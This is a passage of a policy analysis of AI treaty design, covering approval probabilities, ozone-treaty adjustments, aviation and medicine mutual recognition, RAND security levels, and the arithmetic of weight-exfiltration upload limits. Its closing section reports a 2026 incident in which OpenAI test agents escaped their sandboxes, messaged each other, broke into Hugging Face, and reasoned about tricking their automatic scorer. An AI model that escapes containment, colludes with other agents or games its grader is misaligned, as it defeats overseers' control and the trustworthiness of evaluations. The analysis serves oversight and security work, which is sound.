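Experts are better placed than diplomats to estimate p in the approval formula, while B and L depend on what a society values and how much it could bear to lose. Governments could therefore negotiate the required probability when they write the treaty, before they know whose model will be reviewed first, and leave the council to estimate whether a particular model reaches it. Governments could keep the right to overrule an approval by vote, but a government that had agreed to 99% would then have to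 say openly that it was changing the standard, instead of disputing the evidence.

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If five reviewers each have a 20% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, and they err independently, the chance that a majority wrongly approves it is about 6%. But if they all rely on the same test, they will all be wrong when the model passes that test deceptively, and the chance remains about 20% however many reviewers vote. A council with access to several kinds of evidence is probably more reliable than a larger one with a single set of results.

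### Repeated applications

The rules so far concern a single decision, but developers will apply many times. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing, as in the earlier example, and the judge reviews 20 unsafe models over several years. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer that adjusts one model slightly and submits it again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, 14 attempts give the developer a better than even chance of passing at least once. A treaty could discourage this by requiring the developer to disclose every failed attempt and explain what has changed since. The judge could then treat a pass on the fourteenth attempt as weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

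To keep the chance of approving any of 20 unsafe models below 5%, the judge would have to cut the chance of approving each one to about 0.26%. Requiring models to pass two tests that each let through 5% of unsafe models would achieve this if the tests were independent, since 0.05 × 0.05 is 0.25%, but using two versions of the same test would not.

A mistaken approval is more serious if it raises the compute limit for every developer. If the approval covers only Kestrel, the harm comes from one model, and inspectors know where it is. If Kestrel's approval is used to justify doubling the permitted compute, other developers will train at the new level, and some may be less careful. Mistaken refusals rarely have such lasting effects, because a developer with a safe model can apply again.

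If a limit lapses by default, each renewal vote is another chance for it to end. Suppose the parties must renew a cap every two years and each renewal has a 90% chance of succeeding. The chance that the cap survives five renewals is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Supporters of a halt that might need to last for decades would have to win every vote, because a single loss would end it.

### Changing the limits on scientific advice

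The Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer already has a procedure for changing its numerical limits as the science develops. The parties commission regular scientific and technical assessments and use them to decide whether to adjust the limits. Under the text published by METI, Japan's industry ministry, the secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort, with adoption requiring a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

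The majority must also meet a second test, which the parties changed in 1990. Originally, the countries voting in favour had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. The amended text from UNEP, the UN's environment programme, instead requires a majority of the developing countries with special terms under the protocol and a majority of the other parties, so neither group can impose its preferences on the other.

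An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, under the clause quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. For example, the adjustments adopted on 7 December 1995 came into force for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996). No national parliament had to ratify them. Amendments are slower because they bind only the countries that ratify them.

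An AI treaty could borrow this distinction. Countries could change the compute threshold by a vote based on scientific advice, as when Kestrel's home country asks to raise it from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, while a new kind of restriction, such as a ban on certain research, would need ratification. The vote could require a majority of the countries that host frontier developers and a majority of those that do not. This would protect countries that would bear the risk of a model without much of the benefit. But if only the United States and China counted as hosts, each would have a veto, because a majority of two is both. Weighting votes by computing power, as the original protocol did by consumption, would give a veto to any country with more than half of the world's AI chips.

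The ozone precedent is stronger for tightening limits than for relaxing them. The 1990 adjustments, in the Marine Mammal Commission's text, cut production of one group of chemicals to zero, apart from an allowance for developing countries, and planned a 1992 review aimed at speeding up the cuts. If the scientists had been too pessimistic, companies would have paid for substitutes sooner than necessary. An overoptimistic decision to raise an AI limit could do far more damage, so a treaty might reasonably allow two-thirds of the parties to lower the limit but require a larger majority to raise it. The scientists who advised on ozone could also check whether the limits were working by measuring the gas in the atmosphere, whereas advisers to an AI treaty would have no comparable measurement of alignment.

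The procedure is also slow, since an adjustment takes at least a year from first proposal to entry into force. That is tolerable for raising a limit but could be too long for lowering one. At the pace AISI estimated in 2025, the length of tasks AI models can complete would nearly triple in a year, although a working cap should slow the growth. Scher and colleagues let the head of their technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, so the United States or China could end an emergency restriction by withholding approval.

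## Mutual recognition of approvals in aviation and medicines

Under the voting rules described so far, several governments have to study the same evidence about Kestrel and agree on it. Regulators of aircraft and medicines often avoid this work through mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's inspection or approval instead of repeating it. Some proposals for AI borrow from these industries, including the plan by Trager and colleagues to certify states. In both industries, though, authorities accept each other's inspections and routine paperwork far more readily than each other's decisions that a new product is safe.

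### Certificates under the Chicago Convention

The basic rule for aircraft comes from the Chicago Convention of 1944, which also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Article 33, in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), obliges each member state to accept the certificate of airworthiness that another state has issued for an aircraft on its register. The obligation applies only if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

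The Convention also requires a state whose rules differ from an ICAO standard to report the difference immediately, and ICAO then tells the other members. If an aircraft failed to meet a standard when its home state certified it, the certificate must list every shortfall, and the aircraft needs permission from each country it enters. An AI treaty could similarly require Kestrel's certificate to list the tests it failed and those nobody had run, and let other countries decide whether to admit it.

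A certificate of airworthiness covers a single aircraft. Judging whether the design is safe is harder, and an authority that finds it safe issues a type certificate. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention does not mention type certificates, so countries mostly use bilateral agreements to settle how far they will accept each other's.

### How the United States and Europe divide the work

EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures* sets out the working rules for the agreement between the United States and the European Union. Under these rules, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) each give the other's certification the same validity as their own. The current version of the procedures took effect in November 2023, and FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* lists an amendment from June 2025.

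In practice, the amount of checking depends on the product. The authority in the manufacturer's home territory approves the design first, and the other authority then follows one of three procedures. The last column of the table shows how an AI treaty might apply each procedure to Kestrel.

| Procedure | What the second authority does | Examples in aviation | Possible use for Kestrel |
|---|---|---|---|
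| Acceptance | Nothing, since the first approval counts in both places | Minor design changes, most repair data | A small change to the user interface |
| Streamlined validation | Issues its own certificate without a technical review | New propellers and piston engines that need no special conditions or exemptions | A smaller model built by the same methods |
| Technical validation | Examines selected parts of the design itself | Every new type of aircraft, and changes that use new technology | The original model |

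A new airliner therefore always gets a second technical review, even when the two authorities have worked together for decades. Nearly all frontier models would need one too under the same criteria, which include new technology and novel uses of existing technology.

The two authorities also check each other's work afterwards. Each year they examine the files for a sample of the approvals they accepted without review. They must tell each other about significant changes in their systems, including in the functions they delegate to manufacturers. But they may use an audit to question an earlier certificate on safety grounds only if the audit reveals an unsafe condition. They also record the hours the second authority spends on each major project, with the aim of reducing them. This saves money but gives the second authority a reason to look less closely.

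The first authority decides which procedure an application needs. In streamlined cases, the second authority can review that classification only after it has issued its own approval. The system therefore depends on the first authority recognising what is new about a design and disclosing it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In June 2012 Boeing asked the FAA and EASA to certify the first version of the 737 MAX as a modification of an existing aircraft. EASA reviewed it under an earlier version of the procedures and concentrated on the main new features it knew about, such as the engines, the cockpit displays and the electronic controls for the spoilers. Both authorities approved the aircraft in March 2017.

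The aircraft also had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) found that nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to EASA as novel or critical. Boeing's safety assessment had missed the danger of MCAS relying on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

The FAA authorises people at manufacturers to make some findings on its behalf, and EASA recognises that system, so a European approval can rest partly on a manufacturer's own work. Which? (2021) reported criticism of the FAA's lack of oversight, and said that in future the FAA, rather than Boeing, would issue the airworthiness certificate for each 737 MAX. Kestrel's home institute might likewise leave some tests to the developer because it lacked staff or computers. A foreign government that recognised the institute's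 approval would then be relying on the developer's own report, perhaps without knowing it.

Boeing also benefited from a rule that can let a manufacturer assess inherited parts of a design against the standards in force when those parts first appeared. Under the latest standard, the aircraft would have needed a modern, centralised system for alerting the crew. AI developers would probably ask for a similar rule, since a new model often reuses its predecessor's methods and safeguards. But those safeguards may have been adequate only for the weaker predecessor.

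The first crash, of a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that revised the instructions to pilots, and EASA endorsed it the same day. Mutual recognition quickly spread a remedy that turned out to be inadequate. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

### The order of the groundings

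China was the first country to ground its airlines' 737 MAX aircraft, on 11 March, and Indonesia did the same that day. On 12 March, Singapore banned foreign airlines' 737 MAX aircraft as well as its own, while the FAA said there was no conclusive evidence linking the two crashes, according to Fortune (2019). EASA also grounded the aircraft that day. On 13 March, Fortune (2019) reported that Britain and Australia had broken with convention by departing from the FAA's judgment, and that the FAA still saw no safety issue.

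Canada had also initially declined to ground the 737 Max. Its transport minister had said he would not hesitate to fly on the aircraft, but he grounded it on 13 March because of new data, according to Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max*. The United States followed soon after, citing new evidence of similarities between the crashes. Aviation24.be's *The Boeing 737 MAX aircraft has been grounded since* reports that all 387 aircraft were out of service by 18 March.

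The authority that had certified the design, and presumably knew it best, was therefore among the last to act. The Associated Press noted that critics faulted the FAA for letting the aircraft fly while dozens of countries suspended it. In the FAA's defence, it waited for evidence and acted once it had some. After the second crash, the other authorities wanted evidence that the aircraft was safe before they would let it fly, and the later investigations supported them. A home regulator may be slow to doubt its own approval even if nobody is pressuring it, so an AI treaty should let other members suspend an approval without the home regulator's consent.

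### Europe's separate review

The groundings lasted about 20 months in the United States and 22 in Europe. About 20 EASA experts worked on the aircraft during that time, according to EASA (2020). EASA set four conditions for the aircraft's return: investigators had to understand the two accidents sufficiently, EASA had to approve the design changes, it had to complete its own wider review of the design, and crews had to receive adequate training. MRO Business Today quoted EASA's director as saying that the agency had run its own flight tests and simulator sessions and "did not rely on others". However, because of the pandemic, EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests for one kind of failure and planned to finish that work later.

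The review found problems beyond MCAS, and EASA concluded that the weaknesses in how Boeing had developed MCAS "were not an isolated case". A fault in one bundle of wires could have caused the same kind of uncontrolled movement as in the crashes, and EASA concluded that the original certification should have eliminated this risk. EASA's pilots also got simulator results that differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA barred the aircraft from certain high-precision approaches in Europe because Boeing had not run suitable tests of sensor failures during them.

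The FAA published its final approval on 20 November 2020. Business Traveler USA's *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe’s Skies* (2021) notes that Brazil and Canada also cleared the aircraft before EASA did in January 2021. The second full review took European regulators a great deal of work and kept the aircraft grounded in Europe for about ten weeks longer than in the United States. That burden seems modest compared with the benefits of the extra limits and of finding out how far Boeing's methods had fallen short.

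The two authorities kept mutual recognition afterwards. Under the 2023 procedures, EASA must still recognise the FAA's system of delegation, and minor changes still need no second review. Their experience suggests that recognition can survive a serious failure if each side keeps enough expertise to do the work itself. A government that closed its own AI testing institute because it trusted a foreign one would lose the ability to notice the foreign institute's mistakes.

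### Inspections of medicine factories

Mutual recognition between medicines regulators is narrower and covers factory inspections. Before a company can sell a medicine, and regularly afterwards, inspectors visit the factory to check its processes, equipment and records against rules known as good manufacturing practice. If American and European inspectors visit the same factory, the second visit usually adds little.

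The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections, but they never fully implemented the agreement, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). They made progress once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could see how European countries check one another. In these audits, officials from two European countries examine the inspectorate of a third. The FDA observed its first audit in 2014, with British and Norwegian auditors in Sweden, and had observed 13 more by March 2017, according to RAPS (2017), the news service of a professional society for regulatory staff.

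A new agreement that year required the FDA to assess each national authority separately. Its main provisions could not apply until the FDA had assessed at least eight authorities, and the FDA finished the list for human medicines in July 2019, when it recognised Slovakia's. Two allies with long-established regulators therefore took 21 years to get from the first signature to full coverage of inspections for ordinary human medicines. In June 2026, vaccines and products made from human plasma were still outside the agreement's working scope.

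Under *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, accepting another authority's document means "to rely on the factual findings" in it. An authority that receives an inspection report can still draw its own conclusions, and it can reject the report if, for example, it finds material inconsistencies. It may also suspend its recognition of the other authority or inspect the factory itself, although such inspections should be exceptional. Each side must promptly warn the other about defects and recalls.

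Mutual recognition means that European companies no longer have to retest each batch of a medicine imported from the United States if an American manufacturer has already tested and certified it. Since October 2025, European authorities may also rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in other parts of the world. The FDA has similar agreements with Switzerland and Britain, according to its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

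### Why the approval itself usually stays at home

Under the EU-US mutual recognition agreement, a company that wants to sell a medicine in both places must still apply for approval in each. EMA's *Q&A on impact of EU-USA Mutual Recognition Agreement on marketing authorisation applications* (2025) explains how the company can use FDA documents in its European application to prove that a factory complies with manufacturing rules. European regulators still judge whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. The EU's agreements with other countries are similar. EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)* says they cover inspections, information about defects and the testing of imported batches.

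Since 1990 the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) has brought medicines regulators and drug companies together to write common guidelines for testing a medicine's quality, safety and effectiveness. It also created a common application format, so a company can send much the same file to many countries. Each regulator still makes its own decision, and sometimes two regulators disagree about the same medicine.

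Many authorities, especially small ones, go further and use what the World Health Organization calls reliance, in which an authority gives significant weight to another's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. Since 2024, Britain has had a faster route for medicines that certain foreign regulators have already approved, though its own regulator still grants or refuses the licence. Full recognition of approvals exists inside the EU, where one central authorisation covers every member state. Those states share legislation and a court that can settle disputes, but the parties to an AI treaty would not.

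Regulators have good reasons to recognize only each other's factual findings. Whether a factory filters its air properly does not depend on the country, but whether a medicine's side effects are tolerable depends partly on how common the disease is there and what other treatments are available. Similarly, two governments could accept the same score for an AI model on a biology test and still set different limits on the risk they will tolerate, as in the earlier example of governments that need different probabilities of safety.

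### What the AI institutes test together

AI's closest counterpart to these arrangements is the network of institutes that issued the testing guidance mentioned earlier. Its members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change, which removed "safety" from the name, as a new focus on the science behind evaluation.

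Members of the network have run at least three joint testing exercises, the first in November 2024. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools) for problems such as leaking sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. It was meant to develop better shared methods, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), so it did not certify any model. AISI names nine participants in the third exercise, not including the United States.

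That guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers only tests that a computer can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and the interpretation of results. These are most of what a safety condition would depend on. The network plans to work on agents next, but for now it is much more like an early committee on calibrating instruments than like the ICH.

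Institutes can get different results even from the shared part. Evaluators are asked to use the same scoring rules for every model, but the guide lets them vary the prompts to find the best a model can do. This is sensible, since a model may do badly with a prompt that suits another. But one institute could find a dangerous ability in Kestrel that another had missed, even if both followed the guide. Members that accepted each other's results would need to agree on how hard an institute must look for an ability before reporting that it is absent.

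No member of the network is known to have agreed to accept another's test result in place of its own. The closest proposal, the 2025 treaty by Scholefield and colleagues, would have the institutes decide jointly instead of recognising each other's decisions. NIST (2026), the American institute's parent agency, said the institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for high scientific standards.

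### Four supports and whether AI has them

Mutual recognition in aviation and medicines depends on shared measures, accident data, audits of regulators and a right to withdraw. Of these, AI has only early versions of shared measures. The gap is largest for alignment, where current tests cannot establish that a system is aligned.

Sharing the evidence behind a measurement is also a problem. Under the medicines agreement, an authority must send an inspection report within 30 days of a request. The Canadian AI institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would let evaluators withhold sensitive details, including test questions about weapons and methods for breaking a model's safeguards, according to AISI. Publishing these details could help an attacker or let developers train their models on the questions. But a foreign institute that never saw them could not judge the quality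 of the test. Institutes could share this material in confidence, which would be easier among allies than between the United States and China.

The Chicago Convention requires the country where a serious accident happens to open an inquiry. The country where the aircraft is registered may send observers and must receive the findings. After the Lion Air crash, searchers recovered the flight data recorder within three days, and experts from several countries helped read it. No treaty gives foreign investigators similar access to a developer's logs after an AI system causes harm.

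Aviation regulators also learn from accidents because aircraft fly so often. The 737 MAX fleet was making about 8,600 flights a week when authorities grounded it. At that rate, it would have made about 810,000 flights between its first commercial flight in May 2017 and its second crash, or one crash for about every 400,000 flights. The true crash rate was higher because the fleet was smaller at first. That is far too high for a modern airliner, and two crashes were enough to reveal it, but 346 people died in them. Parties to an AI treaty could learn in the same way about frequent, limited harms such as fraud, but they could not wait for a second case of a model escaping human control if the first might be irreversible.

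**Audits of the regulator** are the easiest of the four to copy, because they don't depend on progress in alignment. One institute could watch another test Kestrel and check whether it kept proper records, had enough access to the model and would report a result that its government disliked. The FDA watched 14 such audits before the 2017 agreement, and AI institutes could begin with a similar programme among the network's members. A good audit would show that an institute was competent and independent, but not that its tests could detect a model that was hiding its intentions.

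**The right to withdraw.** Singapore could protect people in its airspace by closing it to the 737 MAX, and the FDA can keep out a medicine if it distrusts the factory. Both controls work because the product has to cross a border. If Kestrel's home institute approved it wrongly, a rival government could stop its own companies from using the model, but Kestrel would still run in its home country. An escape there, or a cyberattack launched from there, could harm people anywhere. Withdrawing recognition would protect other countries only if it triggered something stronger, such as an obligation to stop running the model or a cut in chip supplies.

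### Rivals and false approvals

The best argument for the analogy is that recognition already works between competitors. Europe is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, and still accepts many American findings about Boeing aircraft. Chinese airlines were flying the 737 MAX, an American design, before the crashes. Regulators also started without complete trust in each other. They began by accepting narrow facts, watched each other work and kept the power to check findings themselves. AI institutes have too few experts to test every model thoroughly, so they could gain a lot by sharing routine tests. Smaller countries would gain most, because few of them could test a frontier model alone.

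However, commercial rivals mostly compete for sales, while the United States and China also see AI as a source of military and political power. A country that falsely certifies an airliner as safe is eventually hurt by it, because its own citizens fly on the aircraft, and after a crash the manufacturer loses orders and the regulator loses credibility. If a country falsely certified its own frontier model, it could gain a lead over a rival before anything went wrong.

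A simple calculation shows how this changes the incentive. Suppose that if the home country is first to use Kestrel, it gains 100 units and its rival loses 100. If the model is unsafe, it has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in which each country would lose 1,000 units. By approving an unsafe Kestrel, the home country gains 100 and has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, for a net gain of 50. The rival's expected loss is 100 + 50 = 150. The home country would expect to lose from a false approval only if the chance of disaster were above 10%, and a government that wanted the lead could easily persuade itself that the chance was lower.

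The rival, in turn, has an incentive to refuse to recognise Kestrel's approval even if the model is safe, because refusal delays a competitor. Aviation has some protection against the suspicion that a refusal is political, because different kinds of countries can reach the same verdict. China's early grounding of an American aircraft might have looked political, but Singapore, Britain and Australia soon agreed with it. A treaty dominated by two powers may have no third institute that both regard as neutral and that can examine a frontier model.

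It would help if governments feared a disaster enough to put the harm at well over 1,000 units, because a false approval would then hurt the country that gave it. But governments that afraid would also want their own examiners to look at a rival's model before accepting any approval. As with medicine factories, recognition would then save them from checking routine facts, such as how many chips a data centre has or whether an institute ran a test as described, but they would still have to decide whether Kestrel was safe.

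## Security and containment standards as a checkable condition

Governments that cannot agree on whether Kestrel is safe could still agree on how well its developer guards it. A treaty could let the developer continue if inspectors confirmed that outsiders could not copy the model's weights and that the system could not act outside its own computers and permissions. Nobody would have to prove alignment, so the condition might avoid either capping capability or relying on trust. The 2025 treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues includes security as one of three audits, but in this treaty it would be the main requirement.

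Weights deserve this attention because they hold most of the value of a training run in one file. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimate that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per 750 words. A thief could also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, so the tests and safeguards required by the treaty would no longer provide much assurance of safety.

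### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from the same RAND report. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal weights, and sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed to stop one of these classes.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
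| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

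Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop, but inspectors can see only the measures in place. RAND offers its lists of measures as benchmarks and warns that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. A treaty would have to write one side of that dispute into law. A lack of known breaches wouldn't settle it, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced attacks they knew of had never become public.

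For a treaty between the United States and China, the difference between SL4 and SL5 matters most. SL4 is meant to stop the kind of operation that the top countries can run more than 100 times a year. A model beyond the treaty's threshold would probably be one of the few targets that justify a larger effort, which only SL5 is meant to stop.

The defences needed to meet each security level also increase as attackers improve. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to make attackers with few resources more dangerous. A data centre could then drop a level even if its defences stayed the same, so a security certificate would need an expiry date, like one based on capability tests.

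### Work on the highest level

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The nonprofit SL5 Task Force, which brings together AI companies, data centre operators and security specialists, has since begun writing a standard for it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is the first draft. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It aims to enable companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

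Under the draft, all work on a protected model takes place on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves" inside that network, each in a single building. Only approved, digitally signed code can run there, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Shielded rooms block stray radio signals, and nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone.

Some of these requirements cannot yet be met. AI chips lack some of the protections the draft requires, and chip makers need years to add them. Private background checks may be too weak without government help, and nobody can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat. They think many defences against spies would also work against it, but the draft contains no measures specific to it.

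The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* presents strong security and containment as the route to a safe future. It says that companies' current best practices fall short of SL5 and that, if nothing changes, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it. Nevo wants a national programme in the United States to help them reach SL5 sooner.

Companies accept the principle of securing model weights more readily than they accept the highest security levels. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the elements that recur across twelve companies' policies. Anthropic kept its existing protections when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, but Williams and Freund note that the company now includes SL4 among its recommendations for the whole industry. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says security is one of the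 areas where it must improve "quickly and dramatically".

A treaty that demanded SL5 today would therefore stop Kestrel just as a cap would, but the developer would have a fairly concrete list of things to build, with a target date a few years away. Nobody can write such a list for alignment. If the treaty demanded only SL4, Kestrel might continue sooner, but the two governments most likely to sign could probably still steal it from each other.

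### What a foreign inspector could check

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* sketches a data centre that would suit inspectors well. It has one entrance, thick concrete walls and shielding against radio signals. Guards search everyone who leaves, and several independent devices measure the data on the outgoing cables. A treaty could let each party supply one of those devices, so that no party had to trust another's.

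The table adapts that sketch and the SL5 draft to an inspection of Kestrel's data centre. The last column lists what a rival government might learn from each check.

| Subject | What inspectors would do | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Site access | Walk the perimeter, watch searches, read entry logs | The layout and the guards' routine |
| Network isolation | Trace every cable and look for wireless equipment | Which other sites the developer uses |
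| Outgoing data | Read a meter on each cable | How heavily the developer uses the model |
| Hardware | Count chips and test the security features of a sample | Computing capacity and weak points |
| Staff and code | Check background vetting and the list of approved programs | Whom to recruit, and how the research works |

The first three checks need no judgment about AI. Inspectors can check whether a cable leaves the building, and a meter can count encrypted data without revealing its content. Hardware is harder to check, because a chip can pass a test and still contain a flaw that the inspectors don't know about.

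The last row is the most sensitive. Another RAND report covers the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, which are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Governments would therefore probably let foreign inspectors see the building and its cables long before the code.

Inspection also conflicts with the security it is meant to confirm. An American site built to SL5 would exist largely to keep out Chinese intelligence, but the treaty would let Chinese officials inside. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to install cameras so that chips cannot leave unnoticed. The SL5 draft bans cameras and microphones from areas where protected information is processed or stored. The parties could compromise by putting cameras only at the exits, but inspectors would then rely on the developer's account of what happens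 inside.

Inspections also create a conflict of interest. If Chinese inspectors found a weakness at an American site, they could report it or pass it to their own intelligence service, and American inspectors in China would face the same choice. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for secrecy about sensitive details of the security system for this kind of reason.

Inspectors also can't do much to stop the host government from taking a model. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, and a company has little defence against the state it operates in. Kestrel's site security might reassure a neighbouring country that criminals would not get the model, but it would not rule out seizure by the home country's army.

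### The arithmetic of a data limit

A limit on outgoing data is probably the easiest security measure to write into a treaty, because it is a number. It works because model weights are very large files. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) puts GPT-4's weights at 2 terabytes. Copying them would take about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, and over six years at 10 kilobytes a second.

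| What leaves the site | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| Weights shrunk a hundredfold | 20 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| A 100,000-word text | 600 kilobytes | Under a second | 1 minute |

The slower connection can still carry about 1,700 words of text a second, enough to deliver the model's answers to a research team. But the six-year figure assumes that the file stays large. The second row shows what would happen if a thief could compress the weights a hundredfold, or if developers learned to fit the same abilities into a much smaller model. The limit must also apply to the combined data sent from all copies. If ten sites held the weights and each could send 10 kilobytes a second, a thief could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in under eight months.

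*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks that take days or weeks, and leaks so slow that the model may be worthless by the time the thief has all of it. A company can tolerate the slowest leaks, but a treaty may need a stricter standard, because a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon remains dangerous long after better models have destroyed its commercial value. The treaty's limit on outgoing data would have to give inspectors time to find and stop a leak, however old the model was.

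RAND reports a heated debate among experts about upload limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others thought them both ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. In a Redwood Research article, one researcher roughly guesses that there is about a 25% chance that a limit could cheaply force thieves to get past the site's physical security, and about a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful extra defence. Rinberg reports that Anthropic has already adopted upload limits to protect its weights.

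Limits on data transfer between groups of chips could also support a compute threshold. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. Such a group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run, because training normally requires chips to exchange far more data. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* identifies the weak point as a newer family of training methods in which groups of chips exchange updates much less often, for example once every 100 steps.

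### Protection after release

These limits are much harder to keep once the public can use a model. Rinberg and colleagues note that companies serving users often move hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres each day. If Kestrel's weights also came to 2 terabytes, ordinary outgoing traffic of 500 gigabytes a day would match their size every four days. A thief who controlled the servers could hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers.

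Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the answers a server sends are ones the model would have produced. They estimate that, for a 1-terabyte model with about 1 terabyte of traffic a day, this would increase the time needed to steal the weights undetected from about a day to more than 200 days. The method detects tampered servers but does not protect against a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, so it would help less against a misaligned model than against a spy.

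The strictest security standards do not cover public use. The SL5 draft covers development and internal use, and RAND said in 2024 that companies needed more research before they could serve the public from an SL5 system. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies. A treaty could therefore use containment as a condition for training and studying Kestrel, but it would need a different condition for releasing it.

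### Harm that stays within the rules

Even before release, a well-guarded model can do damage through its authorized users. The last row of the table of copying times shows that a data limit slow enough to make copying the weights take six years still lets a book-length set of instructions out in a minute. If Kestrel gave a researcher a subtly flawed safety method, or code with a hidden weakness, the researcher would take it out of the building without breaking any rule.

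RAND's report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not misuse by authorised customers. That scope is reasonable for a security study, but a treaty that treated SL5 as evidence of safety would be relying on the scale for something it does not measure. Inspectors could confirm that Kestrel's weights were secure and still learn almost nothing about whether people should follow its advice.

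Security would give staff a chance to notice an attempted escape. A model trying to copy itself elsewhere would have to use the same limited, metered connections as a thief, so the copying would be slow. However, a model could also cause harm without moving its weights. It could send commands to outside computers, and commands are tiny compared with weights.

### The Hugging Face break-in

This happened in July 2026, during tests of how well OpenAI's models could attack computer systems. OpenAI ran the models in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without giving them internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models used previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service to reach the internet. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

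*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had placed in separate sandboxes exchanged messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The motive that appeared most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. Some agents refused to take part.

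OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, so an inspector relying on the same tests would probably have passed it. The company did not run its monitoring of the models' reasoning on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. One internal team had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board.

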